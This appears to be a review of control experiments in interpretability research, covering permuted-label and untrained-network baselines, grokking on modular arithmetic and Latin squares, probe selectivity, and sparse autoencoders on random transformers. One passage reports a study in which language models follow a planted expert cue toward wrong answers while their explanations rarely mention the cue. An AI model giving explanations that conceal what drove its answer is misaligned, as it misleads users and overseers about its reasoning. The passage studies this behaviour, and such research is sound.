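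The remaining difference between 0.26 and 0.16 may not come from the rule either. The real-task networks used data augmentation and weight decay, while the control used neither. Majhi also scored the control on its training images but the real-task networks on held-out ones. In a separate group of 96 networks trained on true labels, the mean last-stage quotient was 0.230 without augmentation and 0.171 with it, so augmentation alone could account for much of the gap.

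At the first convolution, the five real-task networks had a mean quotient of 0.73, compared with 1.02 for the permuted-label control. The quotient for the true classes was already 0.742 in the raw pixels and 0.744 in an untrained ResNet-20, because images of different true classes differ before any training, whereas each random class contains images of every kind. Scoring a permuted-label control on its own labels can therefore make structure in the inputs look like a product of the task, a mistake that can be detected by comparison with the untrained control.

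Majhi also asked whether overlap between classes is mainly pairwise. The score is the quotient for three classes together, divided by the largest of their three pairwise quotients. Even without structure, this ratio tends to fall below 1, because the largest of three noisy values is usually too high. To set a null baseline, Majhi computed 40 ratios from random Gaussian points and 40 from an untrained network's activations with shuffled labels. In each case, 33 of the 40 counted as pairwise, with median ratios of 0.93 and 0.97. A count of 83 per cent would therefore not be evidence of pairwise overlap, and the size of the ratio is more informative.

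In the last stage of the memorising network, all 120 triples of classes counted as pairwise, with a median ratio of 0.34. The median was 0.47 in deep layers trained on true labels and between 0.76 and 0.78 in untrained networks. Memorising arbitrary labels produced at least as strong a pairwise pattern as learning real classes. However, Majhi reports only one memorising network, and its 120 triples are not independent replicates.

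### Training runs that merge or stay apart

Some structure does weaken sharply when the labels are shuffled. In *Semantic Space Search Trajectory Networks*, Agudelo, Guigue and colleagues (2026) studied the paths networks take through training. At each step, they listed a network's answers to all its training examples. They grouped similar lists into a single node and linked two nodes whenever a run moved from one to the other. Each graph combines 20 runs that differ only in their initial weights.

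The comparison used plain fully connected networks on seven data sets, four for classification and three for predicting a number. Each data set had 20 runs on true labels and 20 on shuffled labels, for a total of 280 networks. Runs on true labels quickly merged into a few shared paths and ended at one node or in a closely linked group, while runs on shuffled labels stayed apart and often ended at separate nodes.

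Global efficiency summarises the difference. It averages the inverse of the shortest distance between each pair of nodes, counting pairs with no path as zero. The last column below shows how well the networks fitted their shuffled training labels. For the three regression tasks, this is R², which is 1 for a perfect fit.

| Data set | Efficiency, true labels | Efficiency, shuffled labels | Fit to shuffled labels |
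|---|---|---|---|
| Bioresponse | 0.288 | 0.176 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.310 | 0.050 | 100.0% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.366 | 0.009 | 99.4% |
| MNIST | 0.291 | 0.027 | 99.4% |
| Cars | 0.419 | 0.005 | R² = 0.960 |
| CPU activity | 0.733 | 0.007 | R² = 0.949 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.382 | 0.049 | R² = 1.000 |

The direction is the same in all seven, but the size of the difference is harder to interpret because Agudelo and colleagues computed many graph measures and reported those that separated true from shuffled labels most strongly. Incomplete fitting may also contribute to the difference. Two classifiers that answer every training example correctly give identical answers, so they must end at the same node. At 99.4 per cent accuracy on 63,000 images, each network still gets about 380 wrong, and two networks can differ on up to about 760. CIFAR10 provides better evidence, because its networks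 fitted almost all their shuffled labels and the efficiency was still much lower.

Slow training can also lower some of the reported measures, such as density, the share of possible links that are present. Twenty unconnected chains of n nodes have a density of about 1/(20n), so doubling the length of every chain halves the density without making the runs any less alike.

All 20 shuffled runs used one stored permutation per data set. This was necessary because runs with different labels would move towards different answers, and their paths would stay apart for that reason alone. As a result, the 20 runs show only how much the paths vary with the initial weights, not how much they depend on the permutation.

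Agudelo and colleagues replaced between 0 and 100 per cent of the MNIST labels with random ones, in steps of 20 percentage points. Global efficiency fell with each increase. They suggest that when a rule exists, fitting some examples helps the network fit others, so different runs pass through similar partial solutions. This fits Gu and Tresp's earlier description of one way to learn and many ways to memorise. A different learnable rule might make runs merge just as well.

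### Checking a score before training the control

Researchers can often predict which scores a control will match. The easiest check is to compute the score on the raw inputs and on an untrained network. If the score is already high, as with the separation of true classes in CIFAR10 pixels, the inputs may explain it. Computing the score on weights built from the data's principal components also helps, because structure from the inputs may not appear until training starts.

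A second check is whether perfect training accuracy alone raises the score. In most classifiers the final layer is linear, so a network that classifies every training example correctly must have linearly separable classes in its last hidden layer. A linear probe of that layer can recover every training label, whether true or shuffled. Scores for class clustering near the output have much the same problem, especially when researchers compute them on training examples.

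Other scores depend on what the inputs mean for the task. *Feature Collapse* (2023) calls neural collapse "mostly a task agnostic phenomenon" and contrasts it with a tendency for image patches that play the same role in a task to receive the same representation. This tendency can't be defined without specifying each patch's role. A score for it is therefore less likely to rise just because a network has fitted its labels, though only a control can confirm this.

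A version of the symmetry argument gives a more precise prediction for circles in modular addition. Suppose a network trains on the complete table with shuffled answers, and its initial embeddings are independent draws from one distribution. Swapping the numbers 7 and 50 in every input gives another, equally likely shuffled table. Over many shuffles and seeds, the embedding of 7 should therefore land next to that of 8 no more often than the embedding of 50 does. Randomly reassigning the trained embeddings among the numbers should also leave the distribution of their Gini coefficient unchanged.

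This prediction applies only to scores that depend on the order of the numbers. The control's embeddings could still fall into clusters or occupy few dimensions, because neither property depends on which number has which embedding. The control is therefore more likely to undermine a claim that the embeddings are low-dimensional than a claim that they form circles in numerical order, even when both claims describe the same network.

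## Controls for claims about modular arithmetic and finite groups

Controls are easier to interpret in modular arithmetic than in most tasks, because the researcher knows the right answer for every pair of numbers. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, point out that in realistic tasks, unseen examples may share local patterns or correlations with the training data. High test accuracy on such tasks doesn't show whether a network has learned the rule or a shortcut. In a table of sums modulo 113, the researcher can check all 12,769 cells, and guessing gets fewer than one in a hundred right.

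Theory also predicts the structure in more detail than "a few waves". Take a two-layer network whose neurons square their input. Suppose a neuron's input weights are cos(wa + α) and cos(wb + β), with w = 2πk/p as before, and its weight for answer c is cos(wc + γ). It contributes

cos(wc + γ) × [cos(wa + α) + cos(wb + β)]²

to the score of c. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, expand this product into a sum of waves, one of which is

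½ cos(w(a + b − c) + α + β − γ)

If γ = α + β, the offsets cancel and this wave is largest at the right answer. The other waves keep an offset that varies from neuron to neuron, so they average out in a wide network. Waves with mismatched offsets wouldn't help the network add, so a score based on whether the offsets match is stricter than one based only on how dominant the waves are.

Training controls with many seeds also takes little compute. Tang and colleagues needed eight to ten minutes per network on a laptop graphics card, so a hundred controls would take less than a day.

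### The rule and the noise in one network

Partly permuted labels are a common halfway stage between a real task and a task-destroyed control. Doshi and colleagues showed that a single network can learn the rule and memorise the wrong labels at the same time. They trained networks of 500 neurons on half the table for p = 97, after replacing 35 per cent of the training labels with random ones. To measure how periodic each neuron was, they used the inverse participation ratio,

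IPR = Σ|ûₖ|⁴ / (Σ|ûₖ|²)²

where ûₖ is the Fourier coefficient of a neuron's weights at frequency k. The ratio is 1/p when all coefficients are equally strong and rises towards 1 as fewer of them dominate.

Without weight decay, the network fitted nearly all its labels, including the wrong ones, and still had close to 100 per cent held-out accuracy. Its neurons fell into two groups, with high and low ratios. Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time. Removing the least periodic neurons first lowered accuracy on the wrong labels but kept held-out accuracy high. When they started with the most periodic instead, held-out accuracy fell and the wrong labels stayed memorised. The periodic neurons therefore implemented the rule, while the rest memorised the wrong labels.

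Weight decay changed the balance between the two groups.

| Weight decay | Wrong labels memorised | Final held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all | Near 100% |
| 5 | Some | Near 100% |
| 15 | None | Near 100% |
| 20 | None | Chance, after first reaching 100% |

With a weight decay of 15, almost all the neurons became periodic, and training accuracy levelled off near 65 per cent. The network had learned the rule and gave the true answers even for the wrongly labelled pairs, which counted as errors. Training accuracy alone would suggest that it had failed to fit its data. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for the altered and unaltered labels in any partly permuted control.

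A score computed from one layer's weights can also miss a change in what the network uses. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output during training, also helped networks ignore the wrong labels. It reduced the output of the non-periodic neurons but did not remove them, so the distribution of ratios was similar with and without batch normalisation.

Liu and Lu went further and corrupted up to 80 per cent of the labels. They trained ReLU networks for 200,000 epochs on half the table for p = 113, and separated the two kinds of learning by frequency instead of by neuron. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in its output weights and kept only that frequency in all three sets of weights. At 80 per cent noise, the full network got many held-out pairs wrong, but the filtered network got nearly all of them right. The discarded frequencies mostly stored the wrong labels.

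The rule can survive this much noise because the right label is still by far the most common one for each sum. The training half has about 56 pairs for each true sum. With 80 per cent noise, about 11 of them keep the right label, while each of the 112 wrong labels appears 0.4 times on average. However, a network has to learn which pairs have the same sum before this helps.

Keeping one frequency per neuron makes any network periodic, but it doesn't force the output offset to equal the sum of the two input offsets. In a network of 1,025 neurons trained with 30 per cent noise, the offsets came close to that relation, which suggests that the filter didn't create the structure. Applying the same filter to a permuted-label control would test this directly. If the filter only extracts existing structure, the control's held-out accuracy should stay at chance.

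A network trained on partly permuted labels may still contain the rule, even if its held-out accuracy is poor. If it scores high on a measure of circular structure, the researcher can't conclude that circles arise without the rule, because the network may have learned the rule and then memorised answers that mask it. Only a control trained on data with no trace of the rule can support that conclusion.

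### Loops at different levels of permutation

In the experiment described earlier, Tang and colleagues computed a structure score for networks trained with 0 to 100 per cent of labels permuted. For their main score, maximum persistence, they linked points in a cloud at increasing distances and recorded the range of distances over which the most prominent loop existed. In transformers trained on true labels with p = 197, the score stayed at about 0.08 during memorisation and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the networks generalised. In the MLPs' embeddings, it rose from about 0.08 to between 0.29 and 0.35.

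For the permuted labels, Tang and colleagues plot the scores over training and tabulate their rank correlations with test accuracy. These are the correlations for maximum persistence, with standard deviations. A dash marks a level missing from that architecture's table.

| Labels permuted | Transformer embeddings | MLP embeddings | MLP third hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.49 ± 0.41 | 0.76 ± 0.11 |
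| 1% | 0.71 ± 0.06 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.80 ± 0.06 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.69 ± 0.10 | 0.30 ± 0.33 | 0.73 ± 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.08 ± 0.10 | 0.01 ± 0.20 | 0.62 ± 0.05 |
| 50% | – | 0.18 ± 0.17 | 0.56 ± 0.16 |
| 100% | – | 0.06 ± 0.27 | −0.05 ± 0.23 |

The correlation in the MLPs' embeddings varied widely between runs even with true labels, so its fall towards zero there is weaker evidence than the decline in the third hidden layer.

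The choice of score matters too. Total persistence, which adds up all the loops, rose in the MLPs' third hidden layer when the networks generalised modulo 197 but fell when they generalised modulo 113 and 149. A researcher who had not fixed the expected direction in advance could have counted either result as support.

It is uncertain whether the fully permuted networks count as a control with full accuracy, because Tang and colleagues describe training accuracy as high in transformers with 20 per cent or more of the labels permuted but give no figure. The networks probably had enough capacity to fit their labels. Even for p = 197, the transformers' training labels contain at most about 89,000 bits, while a network of the stated dimensions has roughly 310,000 parameters and could hold about 240,000 bits at the lower of the two published rates. Still, the low loop scores would be stronger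 evidence if they were reported with a figure for training accuracy.

Tang and colleagues also measured networks trained on handwritten digits, a task with no cyclic rule. Maximum persistence rose in these networks too, but gradually, and no single loop came to dominate, so a rise alone does not identify a cyclic task. The digit networks differ from the arithmetic networks in too many ways to show how the arithmetic architecture would behave if trained on another learnable rule.

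### Random tables that keep the shape of addition

A shuffle destroys both the addition rule and the true table's pattern of having every answer exactly once in each row and column. A random Latin square keeps this pattern. One can build such a square by placing each answer in turn in a set of empty cells, with exactly one cell in every row and column.

*Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* compares random squares built in this way with disguised versions of addition modulo 97. The disguise renames the first inputs, the second inputs and the answers independently, so it is a renamed-label control that also renames the inputs. The two kinds of table look equally complicated when written as polynomials. Ordinary addition is x + y, while a disguised version has 9,118 of a possible 9,409 terms and a total degree of 190. The random squares have almost the same density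 of terms and the same degree.

All 30 runs on ten disguised tables memorised their training cells and then generalised, with a median held-out accuracy of 100 per cent. The 24 runs on random squares also fitted their training cells, but their held-out accuracy ended below 0.14 per cent. The random squares have the same even spread of answers as addition and the same complexity as the disguised tables, so neither property explains generalisation.

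Guessing would give 1.03 per cent, so the random squares also fail the earlier check that held-out accuracy should be at chance. This happens because an answer that already appears in a cell's row or column is always wrong for that cell, and a network that tends to reuse such answers does worse than guessing. A learner that ruled out such answers could do better. With 30 per cent of the cells known, about 48 answers remain possible for a typical hidden cell, and guessing among them would give an accuracy of about 2 per cent. A random Latin square is therefore a control for the addition rule, but it still has some regularity.

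Counting also shows that almost no random square could be learned well by any method. There are at least (q/e²)^N Latin squares with q answers and N = q² cells. A learner sees only a share α of the cells, so it can receive at most q^(αN) different sets of labels, and it makes one prediction for each. Only squares close to one of those predictions count as successes. The chance of reaching held-out accuracy τ on a uniformly random square is therefore at most

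(2e²)^N × q^(−τ(1−α)N)

With q = 97 and α = 0.3, the bound is extremely small for accuracies of 85 per cent or more, but it doesn't exclude accuracies below about 84 per cent. It also assumes that every Latin square is equally likely, which may not be true of squares built one answer at a time. The 24 trained networks scored far below the accuracies that the bound rules out.

The same paper proves an opposite result for addition. It considers an idealised endpoint of training, namely the networks with the smallest weights that fit the training cells with a fixed margin. As the modulus grows, even the worst of these networks approaches perfect held-out accuracy. The proof builds a network with small weights from roughly log q frequencies, and it extends to every finite abelian group, meaning one in which the order of the two inputs doesn't matter. The paper doesn't show that trained networks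 reach this endpoint.

These experiments measured accuracy. A researcher testing for circles in a disguised table would first have to undo the renaming of the inputs. Otherwise, a Fourier score could be as low for that table as for a random square.

### Tables that are only partly random

Tables with 64 answers allow a finer test because 64 can be factored. In one design, each input has a binary part and a 32-way part. The binary parts add modulo 2, and a random Latin square combines the 32-way parts. The networks' exact held-out accuracy was at or below chance, but they got the binary part right more than 98 per cent of the time.

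Checking only whether the complete answer is right can miss a rule that the network has learned for part of the answer. A control that randomises part of a task needs a separate accuracy check for each part that the randomisation might have left intact.

The amount of training data also affects which parts a network learns. Another table had three binary parts and a random 8-way part. With 20 per cent of the cells as training data, median exact accuracy was 1.7 per cent, but one binary part was already 94.8 per cent correct. Exact accuracy rose to 88.2 per cent with 30 per cent of the cells and 98.5 per cent with 40 per cent. Whether a table is effectively random for a network depends on how often the network sees each random choice. An 8-way random square is small enough for its cells to recur across many training pairs, so the network can memorise the square and still answer new pairs correctly.

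### A true sum, a difference or a random partition

Another kind of control keeps the training labels unchanged and varies what else the network has to represent. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) trained one-layer transformers on 30 per cent of the addition table modulo 97, with a second loss that pulled together the internal representations of pairs in the same group and pushed other pairs apart. Only the grouping changed between conditions.

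The follow-up, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), added two groupings. One grouped pairs whose values of a fell in the same band of about ten numbers and whose values of b also shared a band. The other grouped each pair (a, b) only with (b, a), which requires no knowledge of the answers. The counts below combine three strengths of the added loss, except where no loss was added.

| Grouping in the added loss | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs |
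|---|---|
| No added loss | 10 of 10 |
| Same sum | 22 of 30 |
| Same difference, a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups, with the same sizes as the sums | 0 of 20 |
| Same bands of a and b | 1 of 15 |
| Swapped pairs only | 15 of 15 |

Networks failed to generalise with the random groups, but that result alone could not show whether any wrong grouping blocks generalisation or only one that a network has to memorise. The difference grouping is wrong for addition but follows a learnable rule, and almost every network generalised with it. Howe's explanation is that computing a − b and a + b requires the same waves (cos(wa), sin(wa) and so on), and only the way they are combined differs. The bands also follow a learnable rule but are not periodic, and they blocked generalisation almost as completely as the random groups did.

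The bands did far more harm than the difference grouping, even though they agree slightly better with the true labels. Two different pairs can't share both their sum and their difference modulo 97, so the difference grouping pulls together only pairs with different answers. A full band of 100 pairs has only 19 different sums, so many of its pairs share an answer. Greater conflict with the task therefore doesn't seem to explain the harm, which supports Howe's view that the kind of feature matters. However, several band runs had substantial test accuracy at the end and might have generalised with more time.

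The networks with random groups also show that a network can fit its training labels without learning the rule behind them, even when that rule is learnable. At the highest strength, these networks took 10,000 to 15,000 epochs to fit their true training labels, their held-out accuracy never passed 2 per cent, and no task-related structure appeared. They are a useful comparison for the permuted-label control, which also memorises without generalising but whose labels contain no rule.

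### Matching the size of the weights

Howe's design also controls for weight size. The added loss doubled or tripled the weight norm whether the groups followed the true sums or were random, so the norm can't explain why only the same-sum networks generalised. Howe also trained 15 networks without the added loss, rescaling their weights at each step to match the norm of a same-sum run. None of them generalised, so the same-sum networks had generalised despite their large weights.

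A missing control did affect another of Howe's conclusions. In the first paper, he held the norm at 45 while using the same-sum grouping, and the networks generalised a median of 8.6 times faster than the baseline. The follow-up held the norm at 45 without any added loss, and those networks were just as fast. Howe therefore attributes the speed at that setting to the norm. The grouping helped mainly at larger norms. Each increase of 10 in the norm slowed plain training about 31-fold, but training with the grouping only 1.22-fold.

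Howe reports that structure began to form before generalisation in all 51 runs that generalised. But many quantities change while a network fits its training data, so an early change may have nothing to do with the rule. His more informative finding is that every network that put more than 80 per cent of its embeddings' Fourier power into the eight strongest frequencies also generalised.

Lower values occurred in networks that had not generalised. One stalled network ended training with 28 per cent test accuracy and 54 per cent of its power in eight frequencies, where random embeddings would have about a fifth of theirs. This network would have counted as having the structure under a threshold of 50 per cent but not under one of 80 per cent.

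Howe reused the same seeds at different strengths, so the table's counts overstate the number of independent runs. The reused seeds cannot explain a difference as large as that between 0 of 20 and 22 of 30. The difference also appeared on multiplication modulo 97, where all five baseline runs generalised and none of the five runs with random groups did.

### One set of activations read in three orders

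A wrong-order control keeps the trained network and changes only the order in which the researcher lists the numbers. It tests whether a structure score depends on listing them in the right order.

The non-zero numbers modulo a prime can be arranged in discrete-logarithm order, which turns multiplication into addition of positions. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they return to 1. Listed this way, the non-zero numbers form a cycle, and multiplying by 3 moves each number one place along it.

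Sivasankar trained 60 two-layer transformers to multiply modulo a prime, 20 for each of three primes. For each hidden unit, he averaged the activation over all pairs with the same answer, giving a profile with one value per answer. He then read the profile in discrete-logarithm order, in numerical order and in 20 random orders. The score, described earlier, measures how many units share their strongest frequency. He counted a network as organised once the score stayed at 0.50 or above for 500 steps.

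In 59 of the 60 networks, the score reached the threshold in discrete-logarithm order before it did in either of the other two orders. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the score starts at a different level in each order. Sivasankar measured those levels on 200 untrained networks for each task.

| | p = 59 | p = 97 | p = 113 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 95th percentile, discrete-logarithm order | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
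| Untrained 95th percentile, numerical order | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Untrained 95th percentile, random orders | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Networks in which discrete-logarithm order came first | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Networks organised after memorising but before generalising | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

For p = 97, the score had to rise by 0.26 to reach the threshold in discrete-logarithm order but by 0.45 in numerical order. Sivasankar therefore repeated the comparison with thresholds set the same distance above each order's untrained score, using five distances from 0.10 to 0.35. Discrete-logarithm order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks at every prime, so its head start explains part of the size of its lead but not why it came first.

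It is less certain why an untrained network scores higher in the right order. Sivasankar suggests that averaging over pairs with the same answer may itself create some structure of this kind, but he hasn't tested the idea. It would also explain why untrained networks scored so much higher than random noise in the earlier example from S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects.

All three readings come from the same trained networks, so they can't show that learning multiplication produced the structure. But a researcher who used numerical order to compare these networks with permuted-label controls might find low scores in both and wrongly conclude that the real-task networks had no structure.

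### Where the right order made no difference

Sivasankar also trained 20 networks on each of six finite groups. For non-abelian groups, the waves are not enough, and matrices called irreducible representations take their place. Each group element has a matrix, and combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices.

With the fixed threshold, structure appeared earlier with the representations than with random orders on all six groups. With equal rises, this result was secure on four groups. It held in seven of ten checks on a fifth group and in none of the ten on D₁₆, the group of 32 rotations and reflections of a regular 16-sided polygon.

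Part of the reason is that, for non-abelian groups, the score counts only representations of more than one dimension. When the D₁₆ networks crossed the threshold, 49 per cent of their profiles' power was in one-dimensional representations, compared with 15 per cent in untrained networks. The score therefore left out about half of the structure. Including the one-dimensional representations moved the result in the expected direction, but not far enough to be significant.

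An order meant to be wrong can also be partly right. The data set lists the elements of D₁₆ with all the rotations first, and artificial layers with perfect structure scored 0.61 to 0.67 in that order. On the four abelian groups, most such layers scored 1.00 in the data set's order. That order was actually wrong only on S₅, where the layers scored between 0.07 and 0.29. Testing an order on artificial layers requires no trained networks, so a researcher can check a proposed wrong order before relying on it.

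The time of measurement also matters. By the end of training, most units in a network had nearly the same profile, which makes a layer look organised in any order. Average scores in random orders rose to between 0.47 and 0.63. Comparing only the final networks might have shown little difference between right and wrong orders.

### Claims withdrawn after better controls

An earlier version of Sivasankar's paper claimed much more. The replacement withdraws or revises several of its conclusions and gives the reasons.

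| Earlier claim | Reason for withdrawal or revision |
|---|---|
| Agreement between units on a frequency is a causal precursor of grokking | The experiment changed weight decay after the units had agreed, and never changed the agreement itself |
| The score is the earliest available predictor of the Fourier mechanism | Memorisation comes earlier, and the score predicts the time of grokking poorly |
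| A permutation test shows that the score is significant | The scores from shuffled labels had a standard deviation of at most 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| A late signal on multiplication shows that the precursor is specific to addition | The profile averaged pairs with the same sum, which is not the answer in multiplication |
| On S₅, the group's own representations give an early signal and the ordinary Fourier reading doesn't | The Fourier reading was also early in one of the six runs |

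The permutation test failed in much the same way as Tian's circular shift. A spread of that size is rounding error, so shuffling had effectively left the score unchanged. Even a trivial difference looks highly significant against a null distribution with no spread. Plotting the null scores or printing their standard deviation would have revealed the problem.

The claim that the score predicts grokking failed because it lacked a simple comparison with memorisation. All 179 networks that grokked had memorised their training data first, and on average memorisation preceded grokking by a longer interval than the score did. Within each task, networks whose units agreed earlier were only slightly more likely to grok early (pooled rank correlation 0.18).

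An unposted draft made another mistake by holding the control to a stricter threshold than the main score. The control was a Fourier reading in random order. It was scored with a more lenient measure but had to reach 0.80, while the main score had to reach only 0.50. On one group, the control gave an early signal in 1 of 20 networks, and the draft concluded that random orders removed the structure. At a threshold of 0.50, the control gave an early signal in 19 of the 20.

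## Probe controls, untrained networks and shuffled fine-tuning for large models

Researchers can train a hundred controls for modular addition on a laptop in less than a day, but few can afford to train one large language model on scrambled data. Most use cheaper comparisons. These usually don't change the model's original training, and each tests a narrower claim than a permuted-label control would.

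| Comparison | What the researcher randomises or retrains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe control | The labels given to the probe | Could the probe reach this score by its own flexibility? |
| Untrained control | The language model's weights | Would the same analysis find as much in a network that has learned nothing? |
| Partly random tool | Part of the tool that reads the activations | Did the tool have to learn its features to get this score? |
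| Base-model comparison | Nothing | Was the structure there before fine-tuning? |
| Fine-tuned control | The data for the last stage of training | Did the relation between prompts and answers produce the change? |

### Selectivity

A probe's accuracy may come partly from its own flexibility. To measure how much, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every word receives a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. They defined

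selectivity = real-task accuracy − control-task accuracy

Suppose a probe for parts of speech scores 0.95 on the true labels and 0.90 on the random ones, so its selectivity is 0.05. The probe can evidently memorise a label for each word, so its accuracy on the true labels is weak evidence about the network. A simpler probe that scored 0.93 and 0.60 would give better evidence, despite its lower accuracy.

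*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reports both accuracies for small networks that read a string and track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (parity), the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects (the group S₃), or how deeply the current bracket is nested. For the control, Jiang gave each string the labels of another string.

| Task | Real-task accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
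|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.9997 to 1.000 | 0.498 to 0.502 | About 0.50 |
| Bracket depth | 1.000 | 0.242 to 0.243 | About 0.76 |
| S₃, transformer | 0.938 | 0.175 to 0.179 | About 0.76 |

The parity probe is nearly perfect but has the lowest selectivity, because guessing between two balanced answers gives 0.50 accuracy. Selectivity therefore can't be used to rank probes across tasks with different numbers of answers.

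Jiang's control is also a weaker test of capacity than Hewitt and Liang's. In their design, a word in the test data has the same label as in training, so a probe can score well by memorising. After Jiang's shuffle, a probe can label a new string only by using how common each label was at each position in training. Even a very flexible probe should score at the baseline set by those frequencies, and the control probes did. The result mainly rules out a leak between training and test data.

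Like any probe control, neither design shows where the network's structure came from. Bracket depth, for instance, is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, and Jiang points out that a probe can easily compute it from any representation that contains those counts. The probe would be selective even if the network had never learned to track depth.

A selective probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. Researchers often test this by deleting the probe's direction from the activations and measuring how much task accuracy drops. Jiang found that a newly fitted probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked, so the deletion had not removed the information.

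Jiang then deleted up to 256 directions from a fine-tuned language model, Pythia-160M, fitting a new probe after each deletion. On parity, this reduced the model's accuracy above chance by 71 per cent, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by 2.4 per cent. On bracket depth, the figures were 92 and 42 per cent. The 256 directions make up a third of the layer, so deleting that many does damage regardless of which directions are chosen.

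### A shuffled-label null that changes the design

Shuffling a probe's labels can also change the comparison unintentionally. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. With this cue, three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but at most 6.4 per cent of the explanations mentioned it.

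Eftekharizadeh changed the cue from one wrong option to another and recorded how the activations changed at one position. A linear model of these changes gave each option letter a vector, and the difference between two vectors gave a direction for that pair of letters. The vectors predicted the changes on new questions with an R² between 0.94 and 0.97. Eftekharizadeh then edited the activations along these directions and measured how far the language model's predictions at the start of its explanation moved towards those under the other cue.

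In the model with the largest effect, the fitted direction clearly outperformed random directions drawn to match the spread of the activations. However, directions fitted to scrambled option labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. The null criterion, set in advance, required the upper confidence limit of this share to be below 50 per cent, so the claim failed, which the comparison with random directions alone would not have shown.

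The scrambling used a fresh permutation of the letters for each question. A single permutation for all the questions would only have renamed the options. But fresh permutations also change which letters the questions contrast with each other. These contrasts divide the letters into groups, where all the letters in a group are linked, directly or through other letters. The true labels produced between one and three groups, and the linear model can't estimate a direction between letters in different groups. The scrambled labels produced many more distinct pairs, and all the letters belonged to one group in every simulated shuffle.

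The extra connections did not handicap the null, but they mean the two fits differed in more than their labels. The scrambled directions also combine changes that real cues caused, so they may keep some of the cue's influence, which would make the null stricter than one with no information about the cue. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a failure as "not established" rather than as proof that the explanation ignores the cue.

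A fourth model met the criterion on one measure, but in that case the true and scrambled directions had changed the activations by different amounts. That difference may explain the result.

### Probes on random networks

A researcher can find out whether a probe's accuracy depends on training by fitting the same probe to untrained controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a formal test. The researcher computes a score on the trained network and on B copies with fresh random weights, fitting a new probe each time. The p-value is

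p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

With B = 100, the test changed the interpretation of some familiar probing results. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences well above chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better.

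The other layers may still contain the information despite these results. Much of what identifies a part of speech is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. A probe can beat guessing by using this information alone, so comparing it with random networks is a better way to isolate what training added.

A third experiment used a different null baseline, which kept Pythia-160M's trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of named places and was scored by R².

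| Where the probe read | R² |
|---|---|
| Trained embeddings alone | About 0.45 |
| Last layer, random weights after the embeddings | About 0.38 |

The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations. R² can't exceed 1, so the gap is that many standard deviations because the random networks differed very little from one another, not because the later layers added much geographical information.

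The paper calls correcting such false findings "a low bar", because many incompatible explanations can pass the same test. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that uses only A and one that uses only B both predict the output perfectly. Both could outperform every random network, but each leaves out half of the mechanism. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 would reveal the error in the explanation that uses only B, and setting B to 1 instead would reveal the error in the other.

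The paper also proposes more specific null baselines, such as resetting one block of layers, using a partly trained checkpoint or applying a random rotation to the activations. Some take no more compute than a single run of the network. A rotation keeps the distances between activations but changes what each neuron encodes, so it can test claims about individual neurons. It is of little use for linear probes, which can perform about as well on rotated activations as on the originals.

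### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find features without choosing labels in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Here b is a constant offset. The encoder sets the strengths z, most of which are zero, and the decoder supplies the directions d. Each dictionary entry, or latent, is active on only some pieces of text. If that text has a common theme, researchers often conclude that the language model has learned the corresponding concept.

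In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of inference on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the activations of five versions of each model.

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Fully re-randomised | Every weight matrix, with the mean and variance of the trained one |
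| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but with the trained input and output embeddings |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training |
| Noise inputs | A new random vector replaces a token's embedding at every occurrence |

Ordinary untrained controls may differ from trained networks in weight size as well as in what they have learned. The re-randomised versions avoid the difference in size because they keep the scale of the trained weights. The step-0 networks resembled the trained ones less than the re-randomised versions did, especially in the total strength of the active latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest that weight size may be the reason.

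For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents and asked a language model to explain each one from the text that activated it. The language model then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activated the latent. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise inputs were near chance. The autoencoders' reconstruction accuracy was also broadly similar in the trained and random networks.

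The overlap was not universal. In the smallest models, random networks had lower explanation scores than trained ones, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference. Autoencoders also recovered more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones.

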